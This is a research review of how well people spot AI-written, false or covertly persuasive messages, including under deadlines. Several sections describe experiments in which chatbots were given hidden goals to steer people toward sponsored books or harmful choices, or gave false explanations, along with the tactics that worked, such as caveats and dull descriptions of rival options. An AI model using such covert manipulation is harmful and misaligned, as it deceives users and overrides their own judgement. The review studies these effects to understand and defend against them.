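# How well people detect deceptive or persuasive AI messages under time pressure and in real settings

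## What counts as detecting or resisting a deceptive message, and how is it measured?

Research on how people detect deceptive AI messages draws on the psychology of lying, the study of misinformation and the safety testing of AI systems. Researchers examine whether readers notice that a message is false, that a machine wrote it, or that it is meant to change their minds, and whether noticing helps them. The messages come mostly from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write fluent text and hold a conversation. Some reach people who have time to think, but many arrive in a full inbox or in the middle of a shift.

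Much of the relevant experimental work predates the AI systems covered in this report. Psychologists have spent decades asking volunteers to distinguish lies from truths, and they score the answers with a method borrowed from perception research. AI researchers have adopted this method and most of the vocabulary, but different authors use the same words to mean different things.

### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

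Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that gets round a person's reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Deception, a form of manipulation, is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, takes these definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024).

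A fitness coach who shows a client good evidence that exercise improves health is persuading by honest means. If the same coach shames the client about their body, that is manipulation, even if every word is accurate, because manipulation can play on an emotion without creating a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues use the coach example to make this point, and they concede that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since one conversation often contains both. The coach would be deceiving the client if they also invented an alarming test result.

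It is hard to establish whether a machine misleads people deliberately. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) defines deception as misleading someone "intentionally, knowingly, or purposefully", and there is no agreed test for what a language model intends. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the model a hidden goal. Outside the laboratory, the question of intent remains open, and many messages are false without being deceptive. For example, a student who copies a reference that a chatbot made up, believing it to be real, is communicating honestly under Levine's definition, which does not require honest people to be right. Messages can also mislead through omission or evasion without containing a false sentence, and a fact-check of the text would find no errors.

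### Three judgements, and a result that is none of them

A reader can separately judge whether a message is true or its sender is honest (a veracity judgement), whether a human or an AI wrote it (an origin judgement), and whether it is meant to steer them.

Whether a message was written by AI, whether it is false, and whether it is meant to persuade are separate questions. An AI-written reminder about a dental appointment can be true and make no attempt to change what anyone intends to do. A forged invoice may be entirely the work of a human. A campaign leaflet can quote only correct figures and still exist purely to win votes. A study in which people fail to recognise AI text therefore doesn't directly show whether they would believe a false claim in it, and treating all three questions as "detection" makes the literature look more contradictory than it is.

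Resisting is different again because it concerns a person's belief or choice and requires no judgement of the message. A shopper can recognise a sales pitch and still buy the car, or miss the pitch and leave without buying because they never wanted a car. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that explains why noticing manipulation may not help. Some manipulation bypasses reason by working outside awareness. Other manipulation counters reason by stirring a desire or fear that the person is conscious of but that overrides their better judgement. A warning label adds little in the second case because awareness is already present. Akbulut and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether noticing helps. They found that the frequency of a model's manipulative moves did not consistently predict how far people shifted, but they counted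 the moves the model made, not the ones participants spotted.

Researchers measure persuasion by how much it changes people's agreement with a statement. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message or talking to a chatbot. A comparison group gives the same ratings but gets either no message or a plainer source of information. If the chatbot group moves from 40 to 52 and the comparison group moves from 40 to 43, the effect is 9 points. The same chatbot looks more persuasive if the comparison group read nothing than if it read a decent leaflet. This measure also doesn't distinguish honest argument from manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative."

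Nor does a small effect prove good judgement. Somebody who never budges has resisted the sound arguments along with the bad ones.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reader who calls every message false will catch every false message, so the number caught does not by itself measure skill. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a reader distinguishes false messages from true ones, regardless of how suspicious the reader is in general. Response bias, or the criterion c, is the reader's general lean towards answering "true" or "false". Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that research on misinformation had often confused the two.

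The theory assumes that every message leaves the reader with some impression of falseness. The strength of that impression follows one bell curve for true messages and another for false messages. False messages leave a stronger impression on average, but the curves overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and answers "false" whenever the impression is stronger than that. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

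Two observed rates are enough to recover both. The hit rate is the share of false messages that the reader calls false. The false-alarm rate is the share of true messages that the reader wrongly calls false. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the messages apart. With hits defined as above, a negative c means the reader leans towards answering "false", and a positive c means the reader leans towards "true".

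Take three imaginary readers who each judge equal numbers of true and false messages:

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Percent correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 85% | 49% | 68% | 1.06 | −0.51 |
| Cara | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |

Ben catches far more false messages than Ana because he is more suspicious, not because he is better at telling true messages from false ones. He also rejects nearly half of the true messages, and his d′ is almost the same as hers. A headline could easily present him as the better detector by reporting only the false messages he caught. Cara is about as suspicious as Ana, but her sensitivity is about half of Ana's.

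This distinction matters for any claim about haste or mood. If a deadline made Ana respond like Ben, telling her to relax a little might be enough to fix the problem, but if it made her respond like Cara, changing her attitude would not restore the lost ability. Percent correct falls in both cases, so a study that reports only that figure cannot show which one happened.

Papers differ in what they count as a hit. Batailler and colleagues define it as calling *real* news real, as does *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. This choice doesn't change d′, but it flips the sign of c, so a negative c in those papers means a lean towards believing. A perfect score gives an infinite d′, so researchers replace rates of 0 and 100% with values slightly inside that range. On a test with ten true and ten false messages, one common correction gives a perfect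 score a d′ of about 3.3. Very high values from short tests therefore depend partly on the correction.

### Truth bias and how well people catch lies

The standard reference point for human ability to detect deception is a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006). *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* pools results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people with no training or equipment judged 16 statements from strangers, each lasting under a minute. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified about 61% of truths and about 47% of lies, and the mean d′ was 0.24.

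The average judge had a hit rate of roughly 47.5% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 38.7%, giving a c of about +0.17. This positive c shows a lean towards answering "true", known as truth bias, which is the tendency to judge messages true more often than the evidence warrants. The studies differed much more in how suspicious judges were than in how well they told lies from truths. Where judges caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths.

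Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect deception. Judges are right 54% of the time on average, and they vary so little individually that this average is clearly distinguishable from chance. By the usual statistical measure, the effect is larger than most that social psychologists study. But 54% accuracy is little help to someone judging one particular message. Paying judges does not seem to improve their accuracy much. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, online participants with money at stake judged 200 videos of students giving true or false accounts of a news event, and still did little better than chance.

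AI messages are mostly text, but the lack of a face and voice probably doesn't make deception much harder to detect. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged written transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and more accurately than silent video. Judges also found transcripts somewhat less truthful than full audiovisual recordings, which hints that truth bias may be weaker in writing, though this evidence comes from only five experimental comparisons. In the control group of *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, the median d′ for telling real headlines from AI-generated visual misinformation was similarly low, at 0.25.

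The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by Lea Nahon, Nyx Ng and Bertram Gawronski, a co-author of the fake-news paper above. They conclude that people are rather good at separating true information from false, and that when bias misleads them, it mostly makes them doubt true claims. This conflicts less than it seems to with the poor results for lie detection, because readers can compare a news claim with what they already know but usually can't do the same with a stranger's story about last weekend. A low d′ may reflect a shortage of usable clues as much as poor judgment, and researchers have long argued over which it is. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, tested both explanations and found, among other things, that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent.

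According to Levine's truth-default theory, people lean towards belief because most people are honest most of the time, so listeners passively presume honesty and often do not consider the alternative at all. Something has to trigger suspicion, and Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, list hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as triggers. Levine came to regard the presumption as useful, and dropped the word "bias" from the theory's name because it sounded negative. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the IAI, he argues that checking everything would be unbearable. However, a well-made falsehood may never trigger suspicion, a vulnerability that Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, extends to misinformation and AI.

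If he is right, the usual experiment misses a large part of the problem. When researchers ask participants "is this a lie?", they have already supplied the trigger. People opening their email get no such prompt, so they might miss lies they would have caught in the laboratory.

The psychologist Chris Street has proposed a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people have no default. They use whatever clues they have, and when the clues are weak they fall back on an informed guess about how honest people usually are in that situation. Levine and Street find in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories propose very different mental processes but agree on many predictions about behaviour, which makes them hard to tell apart by experiment. The difference still matters for readers of AI messages, because Street's account implies that people who expect a channel to be full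 of scams will be more sceptical of its messages without needing a trigger in each one.

People may also lean toward judging statements true because they are reluctant to accuse others of lying. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie-detecting AI. Participants departed further from verdicts given with higher confidence, especially verdicts that a statement was deceptive. The researchers think this is partly because calling someone a liar can have social consequences, and partly because people overrate their own skill at detecting lies.

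### When lies are rare

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies. Few inboxes contain such a high proportion of deceptive messages, and the proportion greatly affects the results.

If judges with the average rates above assess 1,000 messages, of which 50 (5%) are lies, they catch about 24 of the lies and accept about 583 of the 950 true messages. That makes 607 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 54% to about 60%, although the judges are no better at the task. They also label about 367 true messages as lies. Only 24 of the 391 messages they label as lies really are lies, so the label raises the chance that a message is a lie only from 5% to about 6%.

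Accuracy rises when truths are more common because people judge truths more accurately than lies, a pattern researchers call the veracity effect. Levine and Hee Sun Park built a model in which accuracy increases in a straight line with the share of honest messages. The 2025 paper *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* reanalyzed Bond and DePaulo's data with this concern about fifty-fifty designs in mind.

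The arithmetic assumes that judges keep the same cut-off when lies become rare, but real people might well become more trusting, and with good reason. Judges who call 39% of messages lies are too trusting if half of the messages are lies, but far too suspicious if only one in twenty is. Somebody who believed all 1,000 messages would be right 95% of the time, even with a d′ of zero. This is the strongest argument for Levine's view that trust is sensible, but it treats every mistake as equally bad. Believing one of the 50 lies may do more harm than needlessly doubting a few hundred honest messages if that lie empties a bank account.

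### Thinking fast and slow

The usual explanation for why time pressure might matter is a two-process account of thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized as fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, and relies on impressions such as how familiar a claim feels. Slow thinking is deliberate, takes time and attention, and can overrule the first impression. On this account, people fall for false messages because they stop at the first impression, so anything that cuts slow thinking short should make them more likely to be fooled.

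Some of the support for the claim about haste comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Batailler and colleagues describe research by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which people with higher scores were better at telling real news from fake, whether or not the news suited their politics. This is a correlation across people, and high scorers may differ in other ways, such as how much they know. Experiments that manipulated how much people reflected gave similar results and are better evidence for the claim.

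In signal detection terms, if slow thinking is what separates true from false, a deadline should lower d′. Under truth-default theory, a deadline could also give readers less chance to notice a trigger, so they would accept more messages on trust and c would move towards "true". On the motivated-reflection view, however, people use their reasoning to defend what they already believe, and the cleverest people do this best. More time would then help partisan readers justify rejecting unwelcome news, and a deadline might do less harm than the fast-and-slow account predicts.

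## How well do people recognise AI-written, false or covertly steering messages when they are not hurried?

If readers with plenty of time already score close to guessing, their sensitivity (d′) has almost no room to fall under a deadline, so an experiment on time pressure could find no effect for that reason alone. Judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a message are already close to chance.

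### Recognising AI authorship

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, tested how well 1,276 people could tell real images, audio and video from AI-made ones. The surveys imitated a social media news feed, and the fakes resembled what anyone could make at the time with publicly available tools. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound.

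Participants leaned strongly towards judging items authentic. They correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those containing synthetic material. If correctly identifying a fake counts as a hit, the false-alarm rate is 35.4%, and the two rates give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.09 and a c (response bias) of about +0.33. These figures are rough because they come from pooled averages. Even so, participants were less sensitive than the average judge of lies in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, whose d′ was 0.24, and more inclined to accept what they were shown as genuine.

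People who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored little better (51.9%) than those who had never heard of it (51.1%). Faces were harder to judge than landscapes (46.6% against 54.7%), and older participants did worse, especially when there was sound. The surveys left out captions and comments and gave no credit for looking up a source, so the results show only how well people can judge by eye and ear. Earlier studies of audio and video had usually reported higher accuracy, which the researchers attributed to easier test conditions, such as showing a real and a fake item side by side or giving instant feedback.

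Text seems harder still. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people did best with voices, less well with images and worst with writing. Online consumers correctly judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews, experienced surgeons 54% of full-length manuscripts in their own field, and trainee teachers 49.9% of school essays.

Ramos concludes that people do not reliably beat chance, which is fair for most readers but probably understates what some of them can do. Only two of the review's 24 text results were significantly above 50%, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. By that method, a panel of eight needs about 85% correct to score significantly above chance. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements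 with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the review did not count their result as significant because there were only two of them. Two raters are also too few to show how well other people would do. In a larger group, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5, which is roughly twice the average for catching lies. In another study, 576 Hungarian readers correctly attributed 66% of narrative texts in their own language.

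Ramos's table of studies doesn't list which models wrote the texts, so it is hard to say how far these scores apply to current systems. A paper published in 2026 can easily use text from a model that has since been retired.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the most capable language models can now identify AI writing about as well as Pangram, a specialised detector, from a single text and a simple instruction. They can often name the company whose model wrote it. Researchers still argue over whether people fail to detect lies because there are no clues to see, but AI text does contain clues, and most human readers miss them. The models could also explain their verdicts in ordinary language, and the explanations matched features that earlier research had found, so people may be able to learn at least some of the clues.

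### When nobody asks the question

Most of these studies asked people directly where a text or picture came from. Nobody asks people this when they read an email, and that difference seems to matter a great deal.

An experiment by Kober and colleagues, included in Ramos's review, suggests that people are better at recognising an AI when they know beforehand that they might be talking to one. Women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Ramos lists only 21 participants, too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely, but its direction makes sense. People who learn only afterwards that their partner might have been an AI have to judge from memory, and they had no reason to look for signs during the conversation.

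Two larger experiments at the University of Michigan dropped the question altogether. In the first, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to give their impression of the sender. The four scenarios covered work and private life, and both strangers and people the reader was close to. The researchers had drafted the messages with ChatGPT-4o, and they varied only what they told readers about the origin:

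- an AI had generated the message
- the sender had written it personally
- it could be either
- nothing at all, as in everyday life

Readers who knew that AI had written the text judged the sender much more harshly, using words like "lazy" and "insincere". Readers who believed that a person had written the same text called the sender "genuine" and "thoughtful". Readers who were told nothing about who wrote it formed almost the same impressions as those who believed a person had.

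Zhu and Molnar compare this with what a reader who kept both possibilities in mind ought to do. Such a reader's impression should be a weighted average:

I_U = p_H · I_H + p_AI · I_AI

I_H is the reader's impression of a sender known to have written the message, I_AI is the impression of a sender known to have used AI, and the two p terms are the probabilities the reader gives each case. Suppose readers rate the known human author 6 out of 7 and the known AI user 4. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should then give a 5. The uninformed readers in effect gave a 6, as though the probability of AI were zero. Zero is hard to defend when 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, though the share of messages that come from an AI may differ. The group who knew that the sender might have used AI still formed impressions that were too favourable.

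A second experiment brought the total to more than 1,300 participants, aged 18 to 84. Molnar reports in The Conversation that frequent AI users were no more suspicious than people who never used it. They too tended to assume a human writer when they had no information about authorship, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the lack of suspicion.

Zhu and Molnar explain their result by selective attention: people judge from what is in front of them and give no weight to relevant possibilities that nobody has raised. Molnar and colleagues found the same pattern in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Observers rated a stranger's visit to a crowded bar as no riskier than the same visit by somebody they knew to be vaccinated, until the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination. This fits Levine's truth-default theory, with the question "is this AI?" as the trigger. A score on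 a direct test is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the same people would notice in their own inbox, and for much AI text that limit is near 50%.

The Michigan experiments measured readers' impressions of a sender, which are only indirect evidence of whether they suspected AI. Readers who knew that an AI was involved clearly minded, so widespread suspicion should have lowered the ratings, though some readers might have suspected AI and not minded. A more serious limit is that the emails were hypothetical, so readers had nothing to lose by trusting the sender.

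### False claims with reasons attached

A reader who stops to check whether a claim is true may well ask a chatbot. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the answer is wrong. They asked 589 people to each rate 20 true and false news headlines on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, which was sometimes correct and sometimes the reverse of the truth, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason for it.

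The explanations came from GPT-3, a model several generations old, and the researchers filtered them for relevance and checked them by hand. The results therefore apply to good false explanations rather than to GPT-3's typical ones.

A false label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The effect on true headlines may be larger partly because readers already believed them, which left more room for belief to fall.

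To explain why even false reasons have such a large effect, Danry and colleagues point to older experiments in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. An explanation can also introduce facts that readers can't check from memory. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a chatbot defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. It cites freeze-drying and chromatography, which a reader could look up and find that manufacturers do use, but then attributes large emissions to them, for which there is no evidence.

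Participants who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a label without an explanation, which gave them only the AI's authority to go on. Trust made no detectable difference to the extra effect of adding an explanation, so that effect probably came from the explanation's content. High scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not protect participants, although high scorers are usually better at telling real news from fake. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe a false headline after the AI explained why it was supposedly true.

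Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The researchers measured how far each rating moved, and honest explanations often match what people already think, so this result doesn't show that lies are inherently more convincing. For example, a participant who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a false one.

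Explanations misled people less about false headlines when they were logically invalid. The researchers call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. For example, given the invented headline "City bans bicycles", the explanation "this is true because the council outlawed all bicycles last week" is valid even if no such vote took place. "This is true because many cities regulate traffic" is invalid, because cities could regulate traffic without banning bicycles. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, a difference about as large as the increase that false explanations had caused. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed that the invalid explanations did not support the label.

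That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If it were right, an invalid explanation should have left more of people's original belief in true headlines intact. Instead, belief was slightly lower, by an estimated 0.31 points, though this could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the two figures would also fit the simpler idea that a muddled explanation makes any headline look a bit worse. Spotting a broken argument also does not protect people from a valid one built on an invented fact.

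### Steering without a false sentence

A chatbot can also influence a choice through the things it mentions and how favourably it describes them. To recognise this, the reader has to notice a pattern of emphasis.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that put product placements in its answers. They had 179 people use it for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One version had no advertisements, a second had unmarked ones, and a third marked them with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

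Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they never noticed it. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unmarked advertisements as *more* credible and helpful than the same chatbot without advertisements, apparently because some took the product links for references. These ratings are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. The advertising was also heavy, at almost eight placements per conversation, and sparser advertising might be harder to detect.

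A larger experiment at Princeton measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, on the understanding that they would receive it. The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. These models are much newer than those in the other experiments on false claims and steering, and the results did not differ significantly between the five.

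| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

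Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving the sponsored books to the top of the list barely changed that rate, in search or in chat, whereas an instruction to persuade raised it to nearly three times the search figure. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

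Most of the detection scores of zero came from people who noticed nothing. When asked directly, 22.3% of people who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its purpose. The detection scores imply a figure of roughly 10–12% for the two groups without active persuasion. Open persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by about ten percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised them by a few. Participants who noticed bias usually knew which book the chatbot had been pushing, and in the open version they knew 80% of the time.

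Outright fabrication was rare in these conversations. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics during each conversation, but they suggest why people had trouble noticing the steering. A shopper can recognise gushing praise but may take a dull description of a rival book as a sign that the book itself is dull.

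Hiding the purpose also cut the share of sponsored choices by about 20 percentage points, mostly because the models toned down the tactics that worked. A company that wants to avoid suspicion has to accept less influence, at least with these models and instructions.

Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so participants who followed the chatbot did not end up with worse books on average. People may have been relaxed about the steering because they lost little by missing it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues used imaginary scenarios in which a bad choice would be harmful. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants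 rated all four, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model was neutral and was meant to help, a second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-goal version, 59.6% with the version that also had the tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral version. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden-goal version and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Sabour and colleagues infer that people are easier to sway about money. But people made more bad financial choices even with honest help, and this accounts for most of the difference. Compared with the neutral version, the hidden goal added about 33 percentage points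 in the financial scenarios and 30 in the emotional ones.

The researchers never asked participants whether they suspected the AI, so of the steering experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary conditions. Some participants mentioned suspicions in their written feedback. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those who used the hidden-goal version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those who used the version with tactics and nobody in the neutral group. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, and these differences could be due to chance. Others may have had doubts without mentioning them, so these are minimum figures. More than three-quarters of participants in every manipulative condition still described the AI as helpful.

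In the financial scenarios, the list of tactics doubled the number of people who remarked on a hidden motive, but almost the same share of decisions went wrong. With about 40 people in each group, the difference in suspicion was only about six people, so the result can't show that noticing a hidden motive is useless. Still, a rise in suspicion across a group doesn't by itself show that the group has become harder to mislead.

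## Does time pressure make people worse at telling true messages from false ones?

Some researchers give a randomly chosen group a deadline and compare its answers with those of a group that has none. Others let everyone take as long as they like and look afterwards at who answered quickly. Only the first method can show that haste causes mistakes. In the second, people may answer quickly because a message takes less time to judge or because they aren't trying as hard.

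Observed response times can hide the harm from haste or exaggerate it, because they also depend on how hard a message is to judge and how much effort the reader makes. An office worker may dismiss a crude scam in two seconds and puzzle over a convincing one for a minute. Her fastest answers will then be her most accurate, even if thinking longer always helps her. A bored volunteer who clicks through a survey without reading also answers quickly, but his answers are mostly guesses, and another minute per question might not improve them.

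### Deadlines on judging news

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans a set of 32 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. One group had six seconds to judge whether each headline was accurate, and the other had no time limit. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer, but nothing for a headline if they missed the deadline.

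The deadline lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%, or about one extra mistake per 32 headlines. For headlines that participants did not recognise, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards answering "false", with a bias of −0.39 without the deadline and −0.34 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The deadline therefore made people less able to tell true headlines from false ones but no more suspicious, like Cara in the earlier example.

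The loss of sensitivity, about 0.26 in d′, looks modest, but the deadline was also mild. When the researchers tried out the headlines without a time limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, less than a second over the deadline. A shorter deadline might reduce sensitivity more. People judging a stranger's honesty could hardly lose this much, because their average d′ is only 0.24 to begin with.

An earlier study, *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), put people under more strain. Participants had seven seconds to judge each headline while remembering a pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid, which left them little attention to spare. They then saw the headline again, with no deadline and no dots to remember, and could change their answer. A separate group judged each headline only once, without time pressure. The main experiment tested 1,012 people on political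 headlines, and a pre-test tested 623 people on politically neutral ones.

Participants believed fewer of the false headlines when they had time to think, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. The result was much the same when the hurried first answers were compared with those of the unhurried group, except that hurried readers also rejected more true headlines that were unwelcome to their party. The design can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the dots, so the later experiment with a deadline alone is especially useful.

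In the pre-test, people who first judged a headline in a hurry were still less accurate when they judged it again without time pressure than people who had never been hurried. With political headlines, this lasting effect appeared only when the news went against the reader's own party. Reconsidering a message later may therefore undo only part of the harm.

### Did haste make people more trusting?

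The two experiments point to different effects on bias. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell about equally on true and false headlines, which leaves bias unchanged. Bago and colleagues did not calculate bias, but a rise in belief confined to false headlines would shift it. Suppose a deadline cuts the share of false headlines that a reader rejects from 70% to 60%, while she still wrongly rejects 30% of the true ones. Her sensitivity, d′, falls from 1.05 to 0.78, and her bias, c, moves from 0 to +0.14, towards "true".

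The memory task might explain the difference, since distraction could affect trust in a way that a deadline alone does not. A deadline can also change what people are willing to say. In *Rushing towards virtue*, researchers told 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire either quickly or slowly, and the quick group gave more socially desirable answers. If participants find it embarrassing to look gullible, some might answer "false" more readily when rushed, even if they believe the headline just as much.

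The lack of change in bias is only weak evidence against truth-default theory, because both experiments asked outright whether each headline was accurate, and that question itself triggers suspicion. The fast-and-slow account fits the results better because it predicted the loss of sensitivity. Motivated reflection, the idea that people use extra thinking time to defend their own side, fits worst. Bago and colleagues found that party loyalty affected hurried and unhurried answers equally. Sultan and colleagues, however, found that with unlimited time, participants with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test favoured their own party's headlines more strongly. They did not detect this pattern under the deadline, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance.

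Some of their other results fit the fast-and-slow account less well. High scorers on the reflection test kept their advantage under the six-second deadline, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from something quicker than deliberation, perhaps knowledge. Participants were also much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before. The deadline slightly weakened this tendency, though it should have strengthened it if fast thinking relies on familiarity.

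### AI-written news on a phone

Both of those experiments predate ChatGPT. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) used false news written by GPT-4 and tested people during their ordinary day. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three fresh news items a day on their phones, taken from the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau. Each student randomly saw the original item, a faithful paraphrase by GPT-4, or a version in which GPT-4 had inserted false information. In a random share of cases, the text disappeared after seven seconds. The students then rated from 1 to 5 how likely the item was to be accurate.

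The reading limit raised ratings of false news by 0.22 points and had no detectable effect on ratings of true news. The gap between the two shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Students rated the AI's faithful paraphrases much like the originals, so they probably did not spot the false items by their AI writing style.

The students had unlimited time to rate each item, but those with the reading limit had to answer from memory, while the others could still see the text. Some of the loss may therefore come from forgetting. People who skim a headline and repeat it later also rely on memory, so the setup is a fair model of everyday reading, but it makes the effect of haste harder to isolate. The students were mostly women in their early twenties, and they learned after every item whether it was true, which may have improved their judgement over the two weeks.

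### Deadlines on spotting AI content

Far fewer experiments have limited the time people have to judge whether something is AI-generated, and the largest of them used images. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, set up a public website where more than 50,000 visitors tried to tell photographs of people from AI-generated images. After the first five images, the site randomly assigned each image a viewing time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Visitors were right about 72% of the time after one second and 77% after five seconds. On the AI-generated images alone, they were right 82% of the time with 20 seconds.

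People achieved most of that accuracy after a one-second look, and extra time added a smaller but useful amount. These scores are far above the 49.4% for images in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, probably because many of the pictures Kamali and colleagues used contained visible mistakes. The pictures came from generators available in 2024, and the researchers describe hands with extra fingers, slack guitar strings and shadows that point in different directions. These mistakes remained even though the researchers had chosen the most convincing of more than 3,000 attempts. Looking longer should help people less as generators improve and make fewer mistakes.

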